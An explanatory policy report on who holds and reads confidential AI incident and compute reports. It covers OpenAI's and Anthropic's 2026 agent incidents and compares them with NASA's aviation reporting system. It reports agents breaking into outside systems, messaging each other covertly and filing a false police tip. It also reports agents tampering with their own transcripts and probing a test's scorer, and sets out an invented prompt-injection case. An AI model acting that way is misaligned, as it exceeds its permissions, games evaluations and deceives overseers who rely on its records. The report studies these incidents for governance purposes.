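# Who holds, and who may read, confidential reports on AI incidents and compute use

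## What the reports contain and what custody and access rules decide

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US laws and bills call these companies frontier developers and set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies know which safety problems turned up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but outsiders mostly don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this gap among the difficulties policymakers would face even if the science were settled.

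*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists four jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting duties specific to such AI by November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since joined them. An incident report states that something went wrong, while a compute usage report states who used computing power, how much, when, and for what kind of work. Both can contain information that a company has good reason to keep from its rivals, and some that it would rather keep from everyone, so lawmakers who require these reports also have to decide where they go afterwards.

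### What is sensitive in each report

A law first decides which events must be reported. California's SB 53 calls them critical safety incidents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the term's four branches. The first two, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has come to harm. The EU's AI Act also mostly covers events that have already caused harm, so both laws leave out most near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but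 did not.

How much a report must contain is less settled. The European Commission's template covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves root causes to a final report. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also want technical documentation on the model and its data. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for.

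Incident files are much longer when they cover AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what an investigator needs after someone compromises an agent. The list includes the full exchange between agent and user, the model's intermediate reasoning, every read from and write to memory, each tool the agent used, and the identity and permissions behind each use. Such a file could easily contain customers' personal data. It could also show an attacker which safeguard failed and how, while other products still have the same weakness. A plaintiff's lawyer could use it to learn what the company knew and when.

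Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence a company logs from the information it discloses. They also warn that an attacker could target a firm with reporting duties purely to force its secrets into the resulting report.

A compute report reveals mostly commercial information. It describes no victims and usually no weakness that could be exploited. A rival can infer from the amount and timing of the computing that a large training run is under way, and a reader who compares the figure with the finished model can estimate how efficiently the developer trains. Google withheld compute figures from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what developers publish, citing trade secrets and the security risk of reverse engineering. A figure can also create legal trouble for the company that reports it, if it shows that a model crossed a threshold and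 the company ignored the duties that came with it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share descriptions of incidents with governments, other participating developers and independent experts. Details of compute, model architecture and training methods would go only to governments.

### Four decisions inside the word "confidential"

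People often argue over whether reports should be confidential as though that were one choice. It bundles four:

1. **Who holds the report?** The custodian may be a regulator, another public agency, an industry body or an independent third party.
2. **Who may read it?** An access rule names the readers, the form in which they see the report and the conditions they must meet.
3. **What may readers use it for?** A use limit bars stated purposes, typically penalties or lawsuits against the reporter.
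4. **What does the custodian publish?** The answer can be nothing, yearly totals, edited accounts or the full text.

Existing reporting systems combine legal protection and public access in different ways. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven systems, most of them run by US agencies. The system for vaccine side effects shields manufacturers and health-care providers from civil liability and makes its data public. California's system for data breaches is just as open but offers no such shield. NASA's aviation system protects reporters and keeps the original reports closed, but releases anonymised versions. A legislature can therefore protect reporters from punishment without keeping their reports secret, although a doctor who reports a side effect reveals much less than a developer who describes a security flaw that can still be exploited.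 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades governance arrangements, also scores the sharing of incident information between institutions separately from the publication of official records.

The choice of custodian matters largely because of the powers that come with it. Across nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run non-punitive ones meant for learning. A body that cannot fine anyone can win reporters' trust more easily, and it has less reason to discourage reports that would make its own past supervision look bad. But it can't order repairs. Kolt and colleagues want a government recipient to have tight information security, the expertise to understand what it reads, the authority and resources to respond, and independence, though an agency could easily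 have only two of these.

### The legal tools

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret, and it doesn't stop a rival from working out the same thing independently. A company can generally give a trade secret to an agency in confidence without losing protection, but publication by the agency ends it, so companies care a lot about what an agency may release.

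Public-records laws let people request documents that a government body holds, and the body must hand them over unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A compute figure fits that description rather well, but an account of how a manager ignored a warning fits it less obviously. A legislature that wants to keep whole incident reports from the public therefore does better to write a specific exemption for them.

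An exemption of this kind normally allows an agency to refuse a public request for a document but does not require it to. It applies only to public requests, and courts, prosecutors and other agencies can obtain documents by other means. Public-records laws usually do not cover private custodians, so keeping a report with one spares the company from disclosure under those laws but also removes one of the public's few means of scrutiny.

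Use limits restrict what people may do with a report after reading it. Under such a limit, a regulator may study a report but not base a fine on it. Another limit keeps the report out of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. Usually the limit protects the report but not the event it describes, so an inspector who finds the same facts elsewhere may act on them. This separation is imperfect, because an inspector who has read the report knows where to look. Kolt and colleagues suggest a broader protection, a safe harbour against liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, modelled on environmental and financial regulation.

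De-identification means removing names and details so that a custodian can share a report without revealing who filed it. It works badly when there are few possible authors. Kolt and colleagues note that the tests a report describes may be enough to identify the developer, and they would give governments the version with names. Totals can also reveal who filed a report. If a custodian announces four incidents of some type in a month, a company that filed three of them learns that someone else had the fourth, and it can probably guess who. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company could file crafted reports to learn about others in this way. Broad categories and deliberate statistical noise make this harder, but they also blur rare events, which are often the ones most worth knowing about.

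### One report and four purposes

An invented case shows why no single set of readers is suitable. A developer discovers that someone used instructions hidden in a web page to make its coding agent copy customers' passwords to an outside server. The flaw is in connecting software that three other companies also use, and nobody has fixed it. The developer's records show that an engineer flagged the software two months earlier and that a manager put off the repair.

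If the purpose is an urgent warning, the three other companies, and perhaps a cybersecurity agency, need to hear within hours. They need the name of the software and a description of the trick, but not the manager's emails or the name of the company that was hit.

Reports meant for shared learning can wait until the investigation is finished. Developers and safety researchers generally read them to learn the whole chain of causes, including any postponed repair, because other companies may be postponing similar repairs. Names add little to what these readers can learn.

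A regulator deciding whether the company broke a rule needs the engineer's warning, its date, and the manager's reply, with both people named, in a form that a court will accept as evidence.

Reports that serve public accountability have the widest readership. Customers want to know whether someone stole their passwords, and voters and journalists want to know which company was involved and whether the authorities acted. None of them needs working instructions for the attack, especially before the other companies have repaired their systems.

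The postponed repair is awkward because it is both the best lesson in the file and the best evidence against the company. Wei and Heim observe that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, since the two goals often call for opposite designs, and that a government that wants both may have to build more than one system. California also probably would not receive this report, because nobody was killed or injured and the agent did not deceive its developer.

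The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, draws a related distinction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It defines information sharing as a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in several directions, in anticipation of future risks. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, normally because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it, mostly by the developer's own staff. In the invented case, blocking the outside server is response, telling the three other companies is sharing, and notifying a state office is reporting.

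The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less in an exchange if taking part can trigger a duty to report. Its members' own agreement instead lets recipients use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum also thinks that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting does. This position serves the interests of companies that would otherwise have to report near misses, but Wei and Heim find that near-miss systems in other industries also tend to be voluntary. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. If AI resembles medicine in this way, most of the lessons would come from events that companies would report only if they chose to.

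### Does protection buy candour?

The usual argument for keeping reports confidential, and for admitting that this has a cost, goes roughly like this:

1. Reporters tell less when a reader can use the report against them.
2. Secrecy hides failures from the people who bear the risk of them.
3. Outsiders have no other cheap way to learn what the reporters know.

Conclusion: the rules have to give up some openness to get candour, or some candour to get openness.

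The second premise is easy to defend. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that when only a few people may see the full details of an incident, nobody else can check the findings or learn much from them. The third premise seems right for now, because developers publish so little.

The conclusion can be challenged even if all three premises hold. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) think the industry is still so opaque that governments can make it more open with little or no harm to other interests. For instance, a developer could publish what its competitors already know and give the government sensitive commercial information in confidence, if the government can keep it safe. They also suggest confidential incident reports to agencies, which could share anonymised findings with other companies.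 This is persuasive for much technical information, but it helps less with the postponed repair, where the company would most like to hide the information the public most wants.

The argument depends most on its first premise, which is the one that needs evidence. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery. But the survey measures what individual doctors say they would do, and frontier developers may respond differently because they are companies with lawyers and, increasingly, a legal duty to report. Wei and Heim also cite research on cybersecurity, which is closer to the AI case, indicating that firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry that a duty to disclose safety test results could lead some developers to test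 less rigorously.

Protection doesn't guarantee reports, though. US railroads got a confidential system modelled on the aviation one and also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Reporting to an enforcer can also help. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim also describe, found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. The study also found that where a state exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies used the exemption to avoid reporting even when the thief had taken the encryption key too.

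A legal duty to report can also be combined with protection for the reporter. Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory reports with non-punitive treatment and compulsory de-identification. The premise is probably weakest on whether companies will report serious, visible harm, because the law can punish silence and someone else may well reveal the event, though Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low reporting of vaccine reactions even under mandatory rules. The premise is more plausible for near misses, and for the frank account of causes inside a report that the company has to file anyway. A regulator can penalise a missing form much more easily than it can prove that a company left out an engineer's warning or stopped writing such warnings down.

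## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who was told about them

Several times in 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' systems without being told to. The law seldom clearly required a report, so the developers mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes when such an incident happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the affected organisation heard about it. These are the dates for three of the incidents, along with when the public learned of each.

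| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | US visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Event | 11–13 July | June | May and August (reports differ on the year) |
| Developer knew | 20 July | August | Late September |
| Affected body heard from the developer | 20 July | 10 September | 8 or 9 October |
| Public learned | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | 23 September | 9 October |

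### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's technical report describes what happened next. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to agents taking a test of hacking ability. The staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in. This match linked the two investigations on 20 July, and OpenAI made a public announcement the next day.

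OpenAI moved quickly once it knew, but its earlier record is worse. In late May an internal team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, and the next day it told the maker of the affected software about a flaw. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tests resumed on 7 July.

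The May observation is a real counterpart to the engineer's warning in the invented case above. It was a near miss when the team saw it, and seven weeks later it became evidence about the company's conduct. OpenAI (2026) did not mention it in its first public statement, though the statement's writers may not have known about it.

The public learned the rest in stages. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, and that OpenAI answered on 25 July that a thorough review was under way. Hugging Face then published its own account, which ran to 23 pages according to Fortune (2026), while OpenAI added a few bullet points to its earlier post. In them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials on four accounts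 at four other services, whose owners it said it would notify directly. The full technical report followed on 26 August. It names some of the other companies involved but calls one only "Organization 1".

In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) note that OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. They add that none of the year's breakouts clearly met the reporting threshold in US state laws.

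### The Medicare statistics portal

In June an OpenAI agent gathering data on Australian public health spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

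OpenAI discovered the access in August, while reviewing its agents' past activity because of the Hugging Face breach. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, in an e-mail to a public mailbox. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. That meeting would have been a better channel, but it is unclear whether Altman knew of the access by then.

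On 15 October, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained that the company's review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. He also admitted that OpenAI "should have been a lot faster".

The size of the review plausibly explains the first delay, between June and August, but not the second, between finding the incident and sending the e-mail, which Fischer and Presta put at a month. That delay came from OpenAI's choice about how sure to be before notifying the affected organisation. Lehane said OpenAI contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that it has identified an incident. In its apology to Australia, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

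Lehane still gave no deadline for future notices. He said some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once, and that each should set its own timetable. For incidents found in its continuing review, OpenAI lets the affected organisation choose whether to be named. If it declines, OpenAI publishes a general account.

According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, complained that OpenAI's notice was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. OpenAI had written to a shared inbox, so it couldn't control who read the message, which was a risk if the e-mail described a weakness in a government website. The government then held the information for 13 days before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

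### The visa applications

An Anthropic model under test submitted 20 visa applications through a live US State Department site. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. One was submitted in May and 19 in August, but reports disagree about the year of the August applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to 2025, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to 2026. Anthropic therefore took either a month or two to notice them, or more than a year.

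Anthropic found most of the cases it disclosed in October by reviewing test transcripts. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to any test in which the model could have reached the internet. The White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* dates the discovery to late September. PJ Media reported that Anthropic contacted officials on Thursday 8 October, but the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said Anthropic contacted it on Friday. The force also told AI companies that Friday that they must disclose such incidents.

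Anthropic published its own report that Friday, leaving out the names of the affected organisations because some had asked not to be named. The State Department's involvement was public anyway, because the New York Times had reported it and a department spokesman had confirmed the number of applications. Philadelphia's police also identified themselves as the recipients of a false murder tip, which another Anthropic model had sent through a web form.

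The police case has the most exact dates of any of these incidents. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and notified the police nine days after that, on 7 October. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, a law would have to require monitoring or a regular search of old records.

Every organisation notified of an incident, including the one affected, becomes another holder of the information and may have its own reasons not to disclose it. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reports that Anthropic's model got around a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts in Georgia. Anthropic told the White House and Georgia's secretary of state, whose office did not disclose the incident even though federal officials urged it to. The public heard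 about it three weeks later, when Anthropic confirmed it to Axios.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI brought in two outside groups after the Hugging Face breach. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked key findings while assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often route such work through lawyers, partly in the hope of not having to disclose it in a later lawsuit. The second group, from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published its findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

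Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked on seven questions agreed with OpenAI on 29 July, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine researchers. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI supplied a much larger one, and they revised their report substantially.

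They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away from its own researchers too. They had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to ask for what they wanted. Several subjects were outside the agreed scope:

- the earlier incidents during training, including those of May
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own network
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
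- how well OpenAI investigated and what it planned to fix

So nobody from METR or Redwood examined the missed warning of late May, though who was at fault depends largely on it. METR has separately set out what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this includes the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had over a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

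METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. There was far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR warns that they probably made errors it did not catch. METR also says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this, but investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be lenient.

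Even on these terms, the outsiders improved the public account. OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR also found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale tampering.

The tampering bears on whether OpenAI had to report at all. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) reviewed the state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the laws arguably did not apply. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived their developer, because public accounts did not show that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought another condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, was harder to meet, so METR's finding may not change the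 answer. Still, the public learned of the tampering, a fact the legal test depends on, only because OpenAI had volunteered for an investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that a reporting law should produce such information, not require someone to have it before the duty to report begins.

OpenAI was in effect the custodian throughout. It held the records, chose the readers, agreed the questions with them and made the final decision on what non-public material they could publish. No special limit applied to the use of what OpenAI itself published, so regulators and plaintiffs may use those reports as they like.

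### Australia's response

The Australian government set up a task force the day after Albanese's announcement. On 10 November it released the 18 recommendations of the resulting Rapid Review and accepted them all. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main ones. Under these, the government should consider requiring misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents to be reported within fixed times. It should also explore protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and consider changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

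On the same day, the government announced a planned law that would give frontier AI companies six duties. They would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as standards change. A new regulator, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, would enforce these duties with significant penalties. The Standard reports that the government plans to introduce the bill next year. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, what counts as an incident, or how soon companies would have to report one.

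It is also unclear who would hold the reports. Under the announced plan, companies would notify "the Australian Government", which could mean the new regulator or some other office. If the body that imposes penalties also receives the notices, companies will care a great deal about limits on how it can use them.

The biggest open question in the plan is how regulators may use what companies report. On 12 October, a parliamentary committee advised the prime minister to expand Australia's "limited use protections", which limit the use of information that companies volunteer. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not mention these protections. One of the accepted recommendations, however, is to explore something similar. The committee was considering voluntary disclosures, but the planned law would require companies to notify, and a government may be less willing to offer protection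 for information it can demand. Head Topics reports that companies that notify on time can expect some protection from penalties. That wouldn't necessarily stop a regulator from using the information in the notice.

Australia's proposed criminal offences complicate incident reporting. OpenAI apparently broke no current Australian law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. One option under review is an offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* describes it as covering developers who did not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful actions. A frank incident report would be among the best evidence of what steps a developer took, unless a limit on the report's use kept it out of the case.

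A use limit, though, probably wouldn't have led OpenAI to send the Medicare e-mail much sooner. OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to finish investigating, and it did not cite fear of penalties. If that is right, the remedy is closer to one that Arnold and Llerena suggest for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with containing the damage, in which the company sends a bare notice first and the full report later. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to notify.

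## Aviation safety reports held by NASA

Australia has yet to decide whether the office that receives AI incident reports will also impose the penalties. The United States faced the same choice for aviation in the 1970s and kept the two jobs apart. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces aviation rules, but pilots and other aviation workers can use the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them. People who write about AI incidents often refer to the ASRS. Bommasani and colleagues give it as an example of confidential reporting, and the Linux Foundation's proposal for SAFE, an exchange for AI security findings, cites it as a model.

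### Why the FAA gave up the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to *CALLBACK* (2026), the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, that airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass such details on to pilots elsewhere.

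The FAA first ran a reporting programme itself, starting in the spring of 1975. If anyone involved in an incident reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases such as gross negligence, crimes and accidents. People who reported incidents could also ask for anonymity, which the FAA would grant as far as the law allowed. The FAA admitted in its circular on the programme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), that fear of enforcement was probably keeping many incidents hidden. The reports it did receive sometimes lacked useful information.

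These terms were generous, but the reports still went to the agency people feared. Reynard, who directed ASRS, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon had misgivings about this despite the FAA's promises. The FAA turned to NASA because NASA had no enforcement powers. Reynard adds that NASA had its own reason to agree, because its researchers studied human error and wanted the data. A custodian that needs the reports for its own work has good reason to look after the people who send them.

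The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA took over the reporting program on 15 April 1976. Under the current agreement, from 1999, NASA receives and analyses the reports, removes identities and publishes its findings. The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), repeats the agency's central promise that it will not ask NASA for the reports, and that NASA will not release them to the FAA or tell it anything that might reveal who was involved. The FAA states that NASA has never breached this confidentiality.

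NASA is independent of the FAA's enforcement powers, but the FAA sits on the committee that advises NASA about the reporting system and helps pay for the system. The sums are small, though. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing to justify collecting the reports, puts the processing contract at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

### One report from filing to publication

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes an incident of his own in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. Accascina thought the controller had cleared him to enter the airspace around a busy airport, when the controller had told him to stay out, and he briefly clipped its corner. He then filed a report. Today, a report like his goes through these steps, which the FAA sets out in its circular and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* covers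 in more detail:

1. The pilot fills in a form, nearly always online. An identification strip at the top holds his name and contact details, and NASA stamps it with the date and time of receipt.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They look for crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on to other agencies, and for hazards that cannot wait.
3. If there is an urgent hazard, the analysts take out the identifying details and send an alert to whoever can deal with it.
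4. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up anything ambiguous.
5. The analysts delete whatever could identify the people involved, including the names of companies and the numbers of aircraft.
6. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as his proof of filing and keeps no copy.
7. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record. They code the most useful records by type and cause and place them in a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

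The strip identifying the pilot has to stay attached to the report until NASA's telephone call with the pilot is over. Once the strip is removed, NASA couldn't name the pilot even if a court ordered it to. Removing the name protects the pilot more than a public-records exemption would, but it also means that nobody can go back to the pilot with further questions.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but the recipients can check it and often have the power to fix the problem. In 2023, for example, NASA told the FAA about confusion over a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office found that its chart for pilots and its chart for controllers showed different directions, and arranged a correction.

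### What the protection covers

What happens to a report depends on its contents:

| Subject of the report | Where NASA sends it | Does NASA remove names first? | Can the FAA use it to impose a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | National Transportation Safety Board and FAA | No | Yes |
| Criminal offence | Department of Justice and FAA | No | Yes |
| Urgent hazard | FAA and others who can act | Yes | No |
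| Any other incident | Public database, if selected | Yes | No |

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the FAA. AI has no such investigator, though several people have proposed one.

The bar on penalties in the last two rows is a use limit. It appears in a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, and extends to information that the FAA derives from a report. It does not stop the FAA from penalising a pilot on evidence from elsewhere, such as a controller's account. For those cases there is a second protection, the waiver. Even when the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

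- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules or the aviation statute in the previous five years.
- The pilot proves that he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The pilot proves this with the returned strip, so NASA doesn't have to tell the FAA anything. The FAA may still put the violation on record, which would rule out another waiver for five years.

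The waiver was once broader. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), a single timely report protected everyone involved in the incident. NASA kept a record of each incident's date, place and type for 45 days so that the FAA could ask whether anyone had reported it. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a controversy. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He considers the use limit essential, but he can imagine a successful system without the waiver.

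### How many people report, and why

NASA now receives far more aviation safety reports than it did at first. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account, gives a total of 1,464 for the first quarter of operation. NASA received 106,087 in 2023 and now expects about 126,000 a year. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which airline and air-taxi pilots filed 53% and air traffic controllers 3%. It has received more than 2.3 million since 1976.

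About 107,100 of the 126,000 reports expected each year would come through airlines, which collect them from their own staff and forward them electronically. In most cases, then, both the employer and NASA have the report. Fewer than 19,000 would come directly from the people involved.

This growth is weak evidence that confidentiality makes people report. Air travel has grown since 1976, and filing has become easier. The total also rises when airlines forward reports that their staff have already written, without anyone deciding to trust NASA. A fairer test would compare the year the FAA ran the program itself with NASA's first year, since the waiver changed little between them, but the FAA gave no count for its year when it announced the transfer. Comparing counts from before and after the waiver was narrowed in 1979 might have shown how much it mattered, but the monthly series in NASA's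 briefing starts in 1981.

So the case rests mostly on testimony. In 1975, the FAA reported, without giving figures, that people's willingness to report near collisions to an earlier programme had depended largely on whether it could keep them anonymous. When NASA invited public comments in 2025, it received 640 and described their support as overwhelming, but people who comment on a reporting system probably like it already. NASA also predicts a significant loss of safety data if the protections end, which is plausible but untested.

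It is also unclear which protection attracts people. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, notes that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver. A pilot who thinks a controller saw his mistake has a reason to file even if he doesn't care about anonymity. Having NASA as custodian is not enough on its own to attract many reports, since NASA expects only about 4,000 a year from its railroad system, which few railroads joined.

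The protections probably still help, because a pilot has little reason to confess to an agency that can suspend his licence. But nobody can use ASRS figures to predict how much more AI developers would disclose to a neutral custodian.

### What the reports cannot show

The published reports are not a fair sample of what goes wrong, because people choose whether to report and NASA chooses which reports to publish. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, which accompany its copy of the data, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database.

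Nobody verifies the reports. An analyst may ask the reporter for more detail but may not check the story with anyone else, and the FAA does not certify the accuracy of the data. The lack of verification matters more for an account of why two people misunderstood each other than for an alert about a chart, because the recipient of the alert can look up the chart.

The reports also can't show how often a problem occurs. The number of reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic kept aircraft on the ground, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. AI incident counts have the same defect. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts cannot distinguish more harmful systems from more widely used ones, and recommends estimating use and harm separately. A custodian of AI reports would therefore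 also need figures on use, which companies may regard as confidential too.

The benefits of ASRS are hard to measure. Reynard believes it has saved lives, but he concedes that nobody can document an accident that didn't happen.

### Europe's duty to report

Reporting to NASA is voluntary, but EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other aviation workers to report listed occurrences, normally within 72 hours. Anyone may report other hazards voluntarily. Reports generally go through the employer to a national authority, which holds them, and a central European database also collects them.

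The regulation also protects the reporter. Authorities must keep personal details out of their databases. Subject to national criminal law, they must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only through a report. Employers may not punish staff for what they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. This approach is called "just culture", and Pustozerova and colleagues suggest something similar for the EU's AI incident reports.

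The American system is partly compulsory, because pilots who write to NASA must still file any reports that other rules require. The United States keeps compulsory and confidential reports in separate channels, while Europe applies similar protections to both. Reynard argues that mandatory systems may collect more reports but that these can be superficial, since reporters worry about how someone will eventually use them, though he offers no measurements. The European protections address that worry, but a legal duty to report cannot make people think carefully about causes.

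### Can a custodian hide an AI developer?

Once NASA removes the names from a report about a missed radio call, the pilot is hard to identify because thousands of pilots could have written it. Frontier AI developers are much easier to identify because there are so few of them. Even with every name removed, an account of the Hugging Face break-in would have described a developer that was testing the hacking skills of many agents in mid-July, and its rivals could easily have guessed which developer it was.

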